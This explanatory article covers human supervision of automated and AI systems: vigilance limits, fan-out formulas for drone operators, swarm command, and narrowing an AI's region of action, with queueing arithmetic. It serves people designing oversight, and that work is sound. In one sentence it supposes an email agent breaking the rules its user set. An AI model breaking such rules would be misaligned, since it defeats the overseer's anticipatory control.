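# Human-on-the-loop supervision of AI: when checking becomes the bottleneck, and when limiting the AI to some situations helps

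## Supervisory control and the work of watching

In human-on-the-loop supervision, an automated system acts by default while a person watches it and can stop or correct it. Air defence crews, nuclear plant operators, drivers of partly automated cars and programmers who use coding agents all work this way at least part of the time.

A supervisor can correct an error only after noticing it, which takes attention and time. If the AI works faster than the supervisor can check, either it waits, losing much of the speed that justified buying it, or it carries on and the checking becomes nominal. One answer is to let the AI act only in a narrow, well-understood set of situations, so that the supervisor can keep up. This idea has different names in different industries and no obvious founding paper.

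### Supervisory control

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and intervenes when necessary, while the system does the moment-to-moment work. With cruise control, for example, the driver picks a speed and the car adjusts the throttle to hold it. The driver still watches the road and brakes when a lorry pulls out.

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, was writing about supervisory control by the early 1970s, but the usual reference is a later report, Sheridan and Verplank (1978). *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* reviewed how people could control vehicles and mechanical arms on the seabed. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and motors that a person controls from a distance. Divers were nearing the greatest depths they could work at, and remote control by hand was awkward because the water was murky, the arms were clumsy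 and signals arrived late. Many undersea jobs also differ each time, which ruled out a fixed program, and nobody knew how to build a fully autonomous robot. The practical solution was to add a modest computer to the remote arm and leave planning and the larger decisions to the person.

A prototype from the same laboratory, named SUPERMAN, illustrates this division. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator places the arm on the nut, records that position and enters commands to grip, turn half a circle and pull. If the arm meets more than a set force, the nut is still on the thread and the program repeats; otherwise, the nut has come free. The operator can save the routine under a single button. During a run, the operator can take control by pulling on the control stick or halt everything with a stop button.

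The operator of such an arm no longer steers it, but instead plans, gives orders, monitors and intervenes. Under the laboratory's definition of supervisory control, the computer could make decisions on its own only for short periods and under restricted conditions, so the idea of limiting the machine is about as old as the idea of supervising it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation sort these arrangements by whether the person is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The simplest way to tell them apart is by what happens if the person does nothing.

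A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves or takes part, while a system with a human on the loop goes ahead unless a person intervenes. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. They find the dividing line between levels five and six of a well-known scale of automation. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level six, it gives the person a limited time to veto before it proceeds. On the scale, this is one more increment of machine authority, but it also reverses the default, so a distracted supervisor delays the work at level five and lets errors through at level six.

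A person out of the loop may give some guidance at the start but takes no further part. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, connect each arrangement to the pace of decisions. Approval suits discrete choices with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. On-the-loop supervision suits work where people may decide too slowly, and out-of-the-loop operation may suit a craft that cannot communicate regularly with its operator.

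The same person can hold several of these positions at once. In an example from Baum and Laux, a car asks its driver to confirm each lane change (in the loop), picks its own route unless the driver objects (on the loop), and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct. The driver may still have some influence over the braking by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control, as distinct from watching in real time or reviewing logs afterwards. Setting limits in advance on where an AI may act is also anticipatory control.

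Some critics would drop the loop vocabulary altogether. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), whose title is modelled on "greenwashing", argues that "human in the loop" makes systems seem safe when their promoters have never explained what the person does. Part of the objection is that the metaphor often doesn't fit. Sheridan's undersea arm had a real loop, in which sensor data travelled up to the operator and commands travelled back down, but a system that sorts or scores cases usually has no such return path. Wilson and colleagues would rather know who takes part, what that person can see, when they can intervene and whether doing so changes anything.

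The term "on the loop" had drawn similar complaints earlier. In the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen recalled Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of nuclear attack to be a false alarm. They wrote that Petrov had 30 minutes to decide, whereas automated systems now decide in milliseconds.

These criticisms weaken loose use of the labels more than they weaken the test of doing nothing. Baum and Laux accept that the right position is typically necessary but never enough, because a supervisor also needs the capacity, information and authority to act. By their definition, someone who signs off every decision without reading it is still in the loop. The labels describe the default but don't indicate whether the person could tell a good decision from a bad one. Wilson and colleagues make an argument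 about language, and propose surveys and workplace observation as future work to show what such people do.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Organisations usually buy automation to relieve their operators, but every function they give to a machine leaves somebody to check that the machine performs it properly. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined the consequences in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mainly for industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, explain that by "irony" she meant a solution that increases the problem it was meant to reduce.

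She argues that a designer who regards operators as unreliable will try to remove them, but designers also make mistakes, and these become a major source of operating trouble. Designers also automate only what they can work out how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Nobody chose those leftover tasks because people are good at them. Two common ones are monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

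Operators need skill to take over, and skill fades without use. Experienced process operators bring a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while beginners make the output swing around the target. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may control the plant like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Takeovers tend to come when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

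Even a skilled person needs to know the current state of the plant. Manual operators, she noted, might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over at once doesn't have that time and has to act on minimal information.

Bainbridge cited Mackworth's classic vigilance studies, which found that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm can replace that watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. A traditional remedy is to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

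Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task", for a reason that matters most with fast machines. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, weigh more factors and apply the criteria more exactly. For the same reasons, no operator can check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable overall. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator's judgement is a poor check on it.

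She also saw that if a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods the person can understand and work at a rate the person can match, even when a more efficient method exists. This is an early form of the supervisor's dilemma, in which the supervisor must either slow the machine down or give up on detailed checking.

*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on a review of existing evidence, which varies in strength. For one study that bears directly on the dilemma, Bainbridge relies on a symposium talk. Ephrath reported there that a system performed worse with computer assistance, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Ephrath and Young, however, found that manual control did better on a single control task but an autopilot did better in the more complex setting of a cockpit simulator, so automation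 seems to help when the operator has a lot to do.

More recent data fit her doubt that human judgement can check a superior machine. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI performed worse overall than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the people and improved it where the AI was not. The review covered many ways of combining people with AI, so it is only indirect evidence about supervisors of fast machines.

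### Workload, awareness and passive watching

Workload is the demand that tasks, including watching a machine, place on a person's limited attention and time. Automation can lower it, raise it or change its character. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns that automation can harm the performance of the whole system when it merely turns an operator's load into more diffuse forms. For example, a pilot using autopilot makes fewer control movements but may use the saved effort to work out what the autopilot is doing.

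That effort supports what researchers call situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Slides by Mica Endsley's firm, SA Technologies, cite the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible failure of situation awareness. The crew seem to have set the autopilot to descend at 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the autopilot worked as designed, and the crew did not know which mode it was in.

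People who only watch tend to lose both awareness and skill, which makes taking over slower and worse. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. The name can be confusing because the problem very often affects supervisors who are on the loop, with a screen and a working stop button. "Loop" here refers to the flow of information to the person, not to who holds control.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the problem by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach or recommend decisions. They compared different levels of operator control. The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the level of control people had kept was a major factor in how much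 awareness they lost.

Endsley and Kiris considered three reasons why watching might reduce people's understanding: lapses of vigilance and complacency, a change in the feedback that reaches the operator, and a shift from active to passive processing of information. Their results suggested that the shift to passive processing was the most likely cause. If they are right, telling supervisors to pay closer attention will not solve the problem, because a person can watch a screen steadily and still understand less than someone who is making the decisions. However, they studied only one laboratory task, and the correspondence they found between awareness and speed does not by itself show that the first caused the second.

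Later experiments divided the work between people and automation more finely. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people ran simulation trials at various levels of automation and encountered several automation failures. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reviewed this line of research and found that intermediate levels of automation improve awareness compared with full automation, but generally by too little to overcome the problem. Better displays are also limited, because a clear account of what the AI is doing helps only when the supervisor looks at it, and people use automation so that they can attend to other things.

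The committee also repeated what Endsley has called the automation conundrum. As automation becomes more reliable, its overseers become less likely to know what they need to know and to be able to take over when it fails.

### Two time scales

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described the problem of speed more than twenty years before Bainbridge. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he observed that "man and machine operate on two distinct time scales" and have serious difficulty working together. By the time a driver reacts and stops the car, he wrote, it may already have run into a wall.

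Wiener also distinguished having the power to stop a machine from knowing when to stop it. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand, because the patient gets no signals about the body's position. A supervisor with a stop button but no timely information has a similar problem. This can happen even when the process is slow. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

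Two quantities make this comparison of pace more exact. Checking time is how long a supervisor needs to judge whether one action of the machine is right. Available time is the time from the first sign of an error until nobody can correct it.

In an invented example, one supervisor watches warehouse robots that fetch pallets. Three features describe any situation the robots meet: whether the floor is dry, whether the pallet's label is legible, and whether anyone is on foot in the aisle. All the combinations of these features make up the situation space. The manager lets the robots act only where the floor is dry, the label is legible and the aisle is empty of people. That part of the space is the AI's region, and the rule for whether a situation lies inside it is the boundary. When someone walks into the aisle, the robot stops and the supervisor takes control. A transfer of control in either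 direction is called a handover.

Suppose a robot sets off for the wrong pallet. The checking time is the 20 seconds the supervisor needs to compare the camera picture with the order. The error first shows when the robot turns into the wrong aisle, and it can be fixed until the lorry drives away ten minutes later, so the supervisor has plenty of time to catch it unless too many other checks are waiting. A robot rolling towards a pedestrian might leave only two seconds, which is too short for a supervisor who needs 20. The boundary deals with that case by keeping moving robots out of aisles with people in them. Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

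Both times can vary for the same machine. Checking takes longer when the supervisor has lost track of the robot and must first work out where it is and why. The available time shrinks when the automation hides a fault. Bainbridge noted that automatic control can do this by correcting for the fault, so that the trend becomes visible only when it is beyond control. A robot that compensates for a failing wheel motor looks normal on the screen until the motor gives out. The boundary works only on features that the robots or the building can detect, so the rule about dry floors can't be enforced if no sensor can tell a wet floor from a dry one.

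Bainbridge's paper also contains an objection to limiting the AI to a region. She wrote that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. When the warehouse robots handle the legible labels and empty aisles, the supervisor is left with the torn labels, spills and crowded aisles, and has less recent practice at moving pallets of any kind. She suggested giving operators hands-on control for a short period in every shift or, where that wasn't feasible, practice on a simulator.

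## How many drones one operator can supervise

Researchers can directly measure how many similar machines one person can supervise by adding machines until the person falls behind. Much of this work uses drones. When Cummings and Mitchell studied the problem in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), it usually took several people to control one uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV), and a US Defense Department roadmap called for one person to control several.

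An operator with several drones has to choose which one to look at, while the rest fly unwatched. How many the operator can manage depends on how long a drone can go without attention and how long the operator takes to correct it.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* builds a measure from these two quantities. Its example is a simple robot that drives in the compass direction the user gives it until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. The robot makes good progress just after an instruction, and on average its progress declines the longer the user ignores it. Neglect time is how long the robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum.

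Interaction time is how long the user needs to bring a robot back to an acceptable level of performance. Users spend little of that time pressing buttons. Olsen and Goodrich list four steps: choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and turning the plan into commands. Checking happens mostly in the second step. Because nobody can see exactly when a user starts thinking about a robot, they preferred to talk about interaction "effort" and compare interfaces. Cummings and Mitchell measured interaction time in seconds.

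Each robot goes through a cycle of one interaction followed by one stretch of neglect. It therefore takes up this fraction of the user's time:

interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time)

If the robots are all alike, the user runs out of time when these fractions add up to one. Olsen and Goodrich call the number of robots at that point the fan-out. It is the same fraction turned upside down:

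fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a drone flies acceptably for 270 seconds after each intervention, and each intervention takes 30 seconds. The drone needs 30 of every 300 seconds of the operator's time, so the fan-out is ten. The operator can help the other nine drones in the 270 seconds before the first needs help again. Either doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time would raise the fan-out to 19.

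In practice, the two times affect each other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for much longer, but writing the instructions could take so long that the user gains nothing. A designer can also lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, so that it takes longer to run into trouble, but this doesn't help if the robot needs to arrive quickly.

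Neglect time also depends on where the robot is working. It gets shorter when trees and rocks are closer together, but it doesn't change when the robot has more ground of the same kind to cover. One operator could therefore supervise more of the same robots in an open field than in a cluttered yard.

### Three kinds of waiting

The operator can keep up with ten drones only if the drones need help one at a time and at even intervals. The operator must also notice each problem at once and never take a break. Real fleets are less orderly, so the estimate is too high.

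Olsen and Goodrich expected interactions to take longer as the fleet grew, because the user has more robots to choose among and more situations to remember. They thought the effort of getting reacquainted with each robot's situation was probably the biggest limit on fan-out (the number of robots one person can control at once), however capable the robots were. Sometimes the task sets a lower limit, since a third robot is no use if there are only two targets.

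Cummings and Mitchell looked at the problem from the vehicle's side and separated three reasons why it might be waiting:

- The operator is already dealing with it but needs time to work out a solution and send the commands.
- The operator is busy with another vehicle, so this one joins a queue. Remote assistants for driverless cars have the same problem when two cars get stuck at once, and queueing theory has a formula for how such waits grow.
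- The operator has not noticed that the vehicle needs help, which Cummings and Mitchell attribute to a loss of situation awareness.

They count the first wait as part of interaction time and add the other two to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example spends 15 seconds in a queue and 45 seconds with its problem unnoticed, the waiting time is 60 seconds and the fan-out drops from ten to four.

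The revised formula treats delay as extra interaction time, even though a drone can wait without keeping an operator busy. Cummings and Mitchell offer it as a more cautious upper limit and do not claim that it predicts exactly how many vehicles a person can control. Because it uses typical waits, it also leaves out the consequences of a particular wait. A drone that circles for an extra minute loses some output, but if a drone is flying towards a missile battery, the operator may have less than a minute to act.

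### An experiment with four drones

To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell recruited twelve people, mostly military officers or officer cadets. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air-defence targets within set time windows. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves. The operator changed the plans when something unexpected happened and answered questions from a simulated superior. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with thirteen.

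Four groups of three people each used a different version of the software. The first group saw the mission schedule as a text table, and the second saw it as a coloured timeline. The third group had the timeline plus warnings of upcoming busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. For the fourth group, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, so these operators were on the loop for the most serious decisions.

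Operators took an average of 81.5 seconds to deal with a drone once they had selected it. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue, and 263.7 seconds when the operator had not noticed a problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones.

Cummings and Mitchell then put the waits from the busier sessions into their formula. The estimated fan-out fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software, and the smallest drop was in the group with the veto. Automating the weapons had cut the time these operators spent on each drone but did not ensure they noticed when a drone needed attention.

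The group that received warnings and suggestions had particular trouble. They kept rearranging the schedule to remove predicted busy periods, which sometimes created new conflicts, and they lost track of the drones while doing so. Several long queues built up late in their busier sessions. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these operators were not effectively controlling even their four drones.

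Each group had three people, so the differences between the versions are uncertain, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few participants. They inferred from inactivity that an operator had missed a problem, and may have included operators who were silently thinking about it. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the waits in seconds do not carry over directly to a real mission. The large share of unnoticed problems is more informative than the exact size of the drop in fan-out.

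### Too much work and too little

Fan-out describes an operator who is busy all the time, but performance suffers well before that. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In the earlier example, each drone takes a tenth of the operator's time, so a 70% ceiling would allow seven drones instead of ten. The spare time is useful when two drones need help at once. The 70% figure is only a rough guide, because it counts every kind of task alike.

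Too little work may also do harm, but there is less evidence for this in drone supervision. Cummings and Mitchell write that boredom and complacency can reduce awareness when workload is low. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) also mentions that underload may harm engagement or vigilance. Both papers rely on earlier work for this, and neither set out to test it. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, unnoticed problems accounted for a smaller share of the waiting time in the quieter sessions, but operators still had seven changes of plan in half an hour, so they were not idle.

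The best evidence that an operator can have too few drones comes from vigilance research of the kind Bainbridge cited. Cummings (2014) considers the findings of this research clear in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, and they give good reason to worry about an operator who watches a quiet screen for hours. But they do not establish how few drones are too few, or that adding drones would make the operator more alert.

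An operator's workload can also change suddenly when drones join or leave a fleet. Hunt and colleagues tested this with 34 people recruited online, who watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and viewers reported its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7. They were less accurate when the number of drones had risen by eight or more since the previous clip than when it had stayed the same. Large drops improved accuracy.

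Small changes had little effect on accuracy, but after a small decrease people tended to rate the workload higher than when the number had stayed the same, as if some of the earlier strain remained. This difference disappeared after larger changes. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a big change resets the operator mentally, and they count this as support for one of their hypotheses. However, their original hypothesis was that larger jumps would move workload further from its usual level, and the ratings went the other way. The clips also tested only whether people could keep track of moving dots, which Hunt and colleagues acknowledge software would mostly do in a real fleet.

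### What changes when the drones fly themselves

A newer experiment gave operators more capable drones and a better display. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed-reality headset display that shows a fleet above a miniature 3D model of a city. Six expert pilots used it to supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting five buildings. The drones planned their own routes, avoided collisions and flew home when their batteries ran low. The pilots launched them, dealt with lost GPS signals and collision warnings, and redirected drones to cover more of the buildings. If a pilot took manual control of one drone, the others carried on or held their position.

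Xu and colleagues paused each seven-minute session three times, hid the display and asked the pilots about the mission's progress and the state of the drones. The table gives the average results. Higher awareness scores mean better answers, and workload is on a ten-point scale. The totals in the last row are the output per drone multiplied by the number of drones.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
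|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the mission | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of the drones' status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered in total | 198 | 382 | about 480 |

Going from five drones to ten almost doubled the total output, but the pilots knew much less about the state of the drones, including which had stopped and why. A manager who looked only at the output would not have noticed that supervision had weakened.

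The lower output per drone with 15 drones is harder to interpret, because some drones may have had little left to inspect. The buildings had 532 inspection points in total, and the largest fleet came close to covering them all. Output per drone can therefore fall because of the task limit that Olsen and Goodrich described, even if the pilots are not overwhelmed.

The pilots' own accounts are clearer evidence of strain. One had time to reroute drones and improve the order of inspection when the fleet was small, but with a large fleet he concentrated on keeping the drones safe and had little attention left for anything else. Another called five drones comfortable and ten "pushing it", and added, "15 I only do in a simulator". Two others preferred ten as a balance between efficiency and effort.

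Xu and colleagues calculated a fan-out of 10.6, using a version of the formula from Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* that replaces neglect time with the time a robot stays active. They treat 10.6 as an upper bound and consider five to ten drones more realistic, because delayed signals, poor video and greater risk would make real interventions slower and more frequent. Six pilots are too few for precise estimates, and seven-minute sessions cannot show how attention changes over a whole shift.

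The realistic range is not obviously an advance on earlier results, since Cummings and Mitchell had already cited simulations in which one person controlled between 1 and 12 aircraft at various levels of autonomy. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but better autonomy does not seem to have greatly raised the number of drones that one person can follow individually. Autonomy has taken over much of the flying, and operators now more often struggle to know which drone needs attention and why.

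Trust also limits the gain from autonomy. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues argue in *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can work alone with how long its operator thinks it can. In the example of the ten drones, an operator who expects trouble after 90 seconds, and so checks each drone that often, can supervise only four, even though each could fly alone for 270 seconds. An overconfident operator leaves a drone alone after it has started to need help.

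Perkins and colleagues therefore treat the robot's ability as setting an upper limit, and the team falls further below that limit as the operator's estimate of the robot's ability becomes less accurate. In their study, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out, and the new one was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) also reports that the new model was more accurate, in a different test setting. If the new model is right, a more capable drone allows a larger fleet only once its operator has learned how much to rely on it.

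### Commanding a group instead of each robot

Some experiments involve far larger fleets. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. They studied a military field exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021, part of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A single commander in a virtual-reality headset directed a swarm of ground robots and drones through a mock town to gather information and find a target.

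The commander gave orders such as "survey this building" to a program that could choose suitable robots nearby and send them instructions. The commander did not steer the robots and mostly did not assign them one by one. The team had also prepared a mission plan, and drones with low batteries could automatically swap places with charged ones. Adams told Oregon State University that the commander, like a quarterback, picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

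This explains how the commander could handle ten times as many machines as the pilots in the inspection experiment. Fan-out applies to independent robots, each of which adds to the operator's work. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* contrasts them with robots that respond to a command as a single unit, such as a formation that follows one leader. Commanding such a unit takes about the same effort however many robots are in it. When a swarm divides into several groups, the work depends more on the number of groups and orders than on the number of robots.

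Adams and colleagues continuously estimated the commander's workload from measurements of mental effort, speech, hearing and physical activity, and from a model of visual demand. Only 3.2% of 12,181 usable estimates were in the overload range, although the commanders entered it frequently. ZME Science, a popular-science site, reports that overload often came more from having to devise new tactics or reassign tasks than from the number of robots. If so, planning had replaced monitoring as the limit on supervision.

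The evidence is limited because only two commanders took part, both trained members of the team that developed the system. Printed tags stood in for people, bombs and other objects, which made them easy for the robots to recognise. A low workload also does not show that the commander could have spotted a single robot doing the wrong thing.

*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025), a dissertation with three experiments, found that group commands were necessary for very large teams but made it harder for the operator to see what individual robots were doing and to direct them. This drawback was tolerable at Fort Campbell because the robots were cheap and one put out of action could later rejoin the mission. It would be harder to accept where one robot's mistake could kill someone.

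## Giving the AI only some of the situations

In the drone experiments, researchers added machines until the operator fell behind. A designer can also start from what one supervisor can manage and limit the AI's work to fit. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), a review of human control over AI, says that designers may have to reduce the speed or scope of the AI's decisions to match what people can supervise, which gives up some of the AI's value.

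Unlike slowing the AI down, which makes every case take longer, limiting it to some situations loses speed only on the cases it no longer handles. If it keeps the cases that are quick to check, the lost speed is mostly on cases where checking would have used up the time saved anyway.

### Why a narrow region saves time

In an invented example, an online shop has one supervisor and an AI to decide refund requests. The AI could decide every request, but the manager lets it decide only when the customer has sent the item back unopened, the warehouse has scanned it in and the price was under £50. Requests about damaged goods, missing parcels and gifts without a receipt go to the supervisor.

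In this region, the supervisor already knows the right answer, which is to refund the full price to the card used to buy the item. The supervisor can check the AI's answer by comparing two lines on a screen. A damage claim has no standard answer, so the supervisor has to read the messages, study the photographs and form an opinion before judging the AI's answer.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) draws a similar contrast for police work. A tool built for one task, such as matching faces, gives a short answer with a known error rate, and the officer decides whether the answer makes sense alongside facts that the tool lacks. When a general-purpose model writes a whole analysis, a reviewer must already know or work out the correct analysis to spot a mistake, which is the work the model was supposed to save. The paper is a preprint and has not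 yet been peer reviewed. Its argument fits the damage claims well but is too strong as a general rule, since some answers, such as a completed crossword, are much easier to check than to find.

Limiting the AI to fewer situations also leaves fewer of its actions to check. This helps only if the supervisor can handle the other cases by hand faster than they could check the AI's handling of them. That is quite plausible for hard cases. To check a damage claim properly, for example, a supervisor has to decide the claim themselves, read the AI's reasoning, and then work out the reason for any difference between their decision and the AI's.

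The manager can also choose the region to suit the time available. A supervisor can correct an error if:

time to notice + checking time + time to act < available time

Suppose the bank sends each refund five minutes after the AI approves it, and the supervisor can cancel it until then. A wrong refund appears on the screen as soon as the AI approves it, so the supervisor has five minutes to notice and cancel it. The time taken to notice includes any time the refund waits in a queue of unchecked decisions. If store credit reaches the customer at once, the supervisor has no time to cancel it, so the manager should keep it out of the region or add a delay.

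The manager also needs to know roughly what an AI does well. Cummings, cited by the National Academies, ranks tasks by how hard they are to automate. Tasks based on skills are fairly easy if the sensors are good. Tasks that depend on rules are harder, followed by those that need knowledge and then expertise, especially when uncertainty is high. By this ranking, the damage claims, which need judgement, would be harder to automate than the routine refunds, which follow rules.

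A clear boundary also helps the supervisor notice when the AI is working beyond its competence. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), supervision relies on the operator recognising behaviour outside the system's "competence envelope", which gets harder when the behaviour shifts over time or the possible outputs are very varied. If the AI handles only a narrow range of situations, the supervisor has fewer kinds of output to learn and can spot some of these cases by checking whether the situation falls outside the boundary.

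### Approving the region beforehand

Some AI actions take effect before anyone could respond. People can't check these actions one at a time, but they can decide in advance in which situations the AI may take them. Baum and Laux count such anticipatory control as on-the-loop only if it targets a particular use of the system and people can both inspect the results and revise the limits. They regard a limit that nobody can revisit as ordinary design.

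Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of an AI agent that handles a research leader's email. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, books meetings and declines minor requests, processing dozens of items an hour. If she approved every action, she would lose most of the time she hoped to save. Occasional reviews of overall patterns would be too coarse to protect, say, a colleague's unpublished results. So before the agent starts, she writes down rules, values and constraints, and the conditions under which it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she reads the logs and revises the rules.

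They connect this to Sheridan's account of supervisory control. Monitoring is the hardest part of the supervisor's job to sustain, and fast automation leaves the least time for it. The supervisor therefore shifts effort to planning the task and teaching it to the computer beforehand, and to learning from the results afterwards, when there is less hurry.

This arrangement can fail if the research leader forgets a rule, the system misinterprets one, the agent breaks one, or she misses the problem in the logs. Baum and colleagues also discuss the danger of an illusion of control. Their argument is philosophical and doesn't establish how well people write such rules. Approving a region in advance also requires different evidence from checking one action. The person has to know how the AI performs across the whole region, especially near its boundary, and what it does when a situation moves outside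 it.

### The refund desk in numbers

In the same invented example, requests arrive at random moments, one per minute on average, and each takes 50 seconds to handle by hand. If the AI decides everything, the supervisor needs 10 seconds to check each decision in the routine half and 100 seconds to check each of the others. If the AI decides only the routine half, the supervisor still needs 10 seconds to check each of those decisions and handles the other half by hand.

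Because requests arrive at random, some come while the supervisor is still busy with an earlier one. A standard result in queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, gives the average time that a request waits before the supervisor starts on it:

mean wait = λE[S²] ÷ (2(1 − ρ))

- λ (lambda) is the arrival rate, here 1/60 of a request per second.
- S is the time the supervisor spends on one request, and E[S] is its average.
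- E[S²] is the average of the squared times, so long jobs count for much more than short ones.
- ρ (rho) is the share of time the supervisor is busy, which equals λ × E[S].

When the AI decides everything, the average job takes (10 + 100) ÷ 2 = 55 seconds, so the supervisor is busy 55/60 of the time, or 92%. The average squared time is (10² + 100²) ÷ 2 = 5,050. The mean wait is (5,050 ÷ 60) ÷ (2 × 5/60) = 505 seconds. The same steps give the other two columns.

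| | Everything by hand | AI decides everything | AI decides the routine half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's time per request | 50 s | 55 s | 30 s |
| Share of time busy | 83% | 92% | 50% |
| Mean wait | 125 s | 505 s | about 22 s |

Giving the AI every situation adds only five seconds of work per request but makes the average wait four times as long. This is partly because the supervisor has almost no spare time to clear a backlog, and partly because the checks vary in length, so one 100-second check can hold up several 10-second ones. If every check took exactly 55 seconds, the average wait would be about 303 seconds.

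The bank sends the money after five minutes, so if the AI decided every refund, a typical check would start too late. The shop could hold every refund until the supervisor had checked it, but then customers would wait longer than they did before the shop bought the AI. If the AI decided only the routine half, the average wait and check would fit easily into five minutes, although a few refunds would still wait much longer.

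The first two arrangements also keep the supervisor busy for more than 70% of the time, the level above which Cummings and Mitchell reported worse performance among drone operators. The formula leaves out this effect. It also assumes that the supervisor never tires or takes a break, and that the average arrival rate stays the same all day. It covers only the supervisor's time. If the AI were much better than the supervisor at damage claims, the shop might accept the longer waits or do without the checks.

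### When narrowing pays

The example assumes that sorting requests into routine and other takes no time. If the supervisor has to do the sorting, it can cancel the gain. Let p be the share of cases inside the region, m the time to handle a case by hand, c the time to check a case inside the region, and b the time the supervisor spends on each case deciding whether it is inside. Without the AI, each case takes m. Narrow use of the AI saves time if:

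b + pc + (1 − p)m < m

Taking (1 − p)m from both sides leaves b + pc < pm, and so:

b < p(m − c)

At the refund desk, p(m − c) is 0.5 × (50 − 10) = 20 seconds, so sorting has to take less than 20 seconds of the supervisor's time per request. A program that sorts requests by reading the price and the warehouse scan would take none. If the supervisor had to spend 25 seconds reading each request to see whether it was routine, the shop would do better without the AI.

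Sorting has to take less than about 19 seconds to shorten the mean wait. At exactly 20 seconds, the supervisor does as much work as before, but the mean wait rises from 125 to 145 seconds because the jobs vary more in length.

The formula also shows when a region is too small to be worthwhile. If only a tenth of the requests were routine, the limit on sorting time would fall to four seconds. Even so, a small region can shorten waits considerably at a busy desk. If sorting took no time, the AI would lower the supervisor's workload only from 83% to 77%, but the mean wait would drop from 125 to about 81 seconds.

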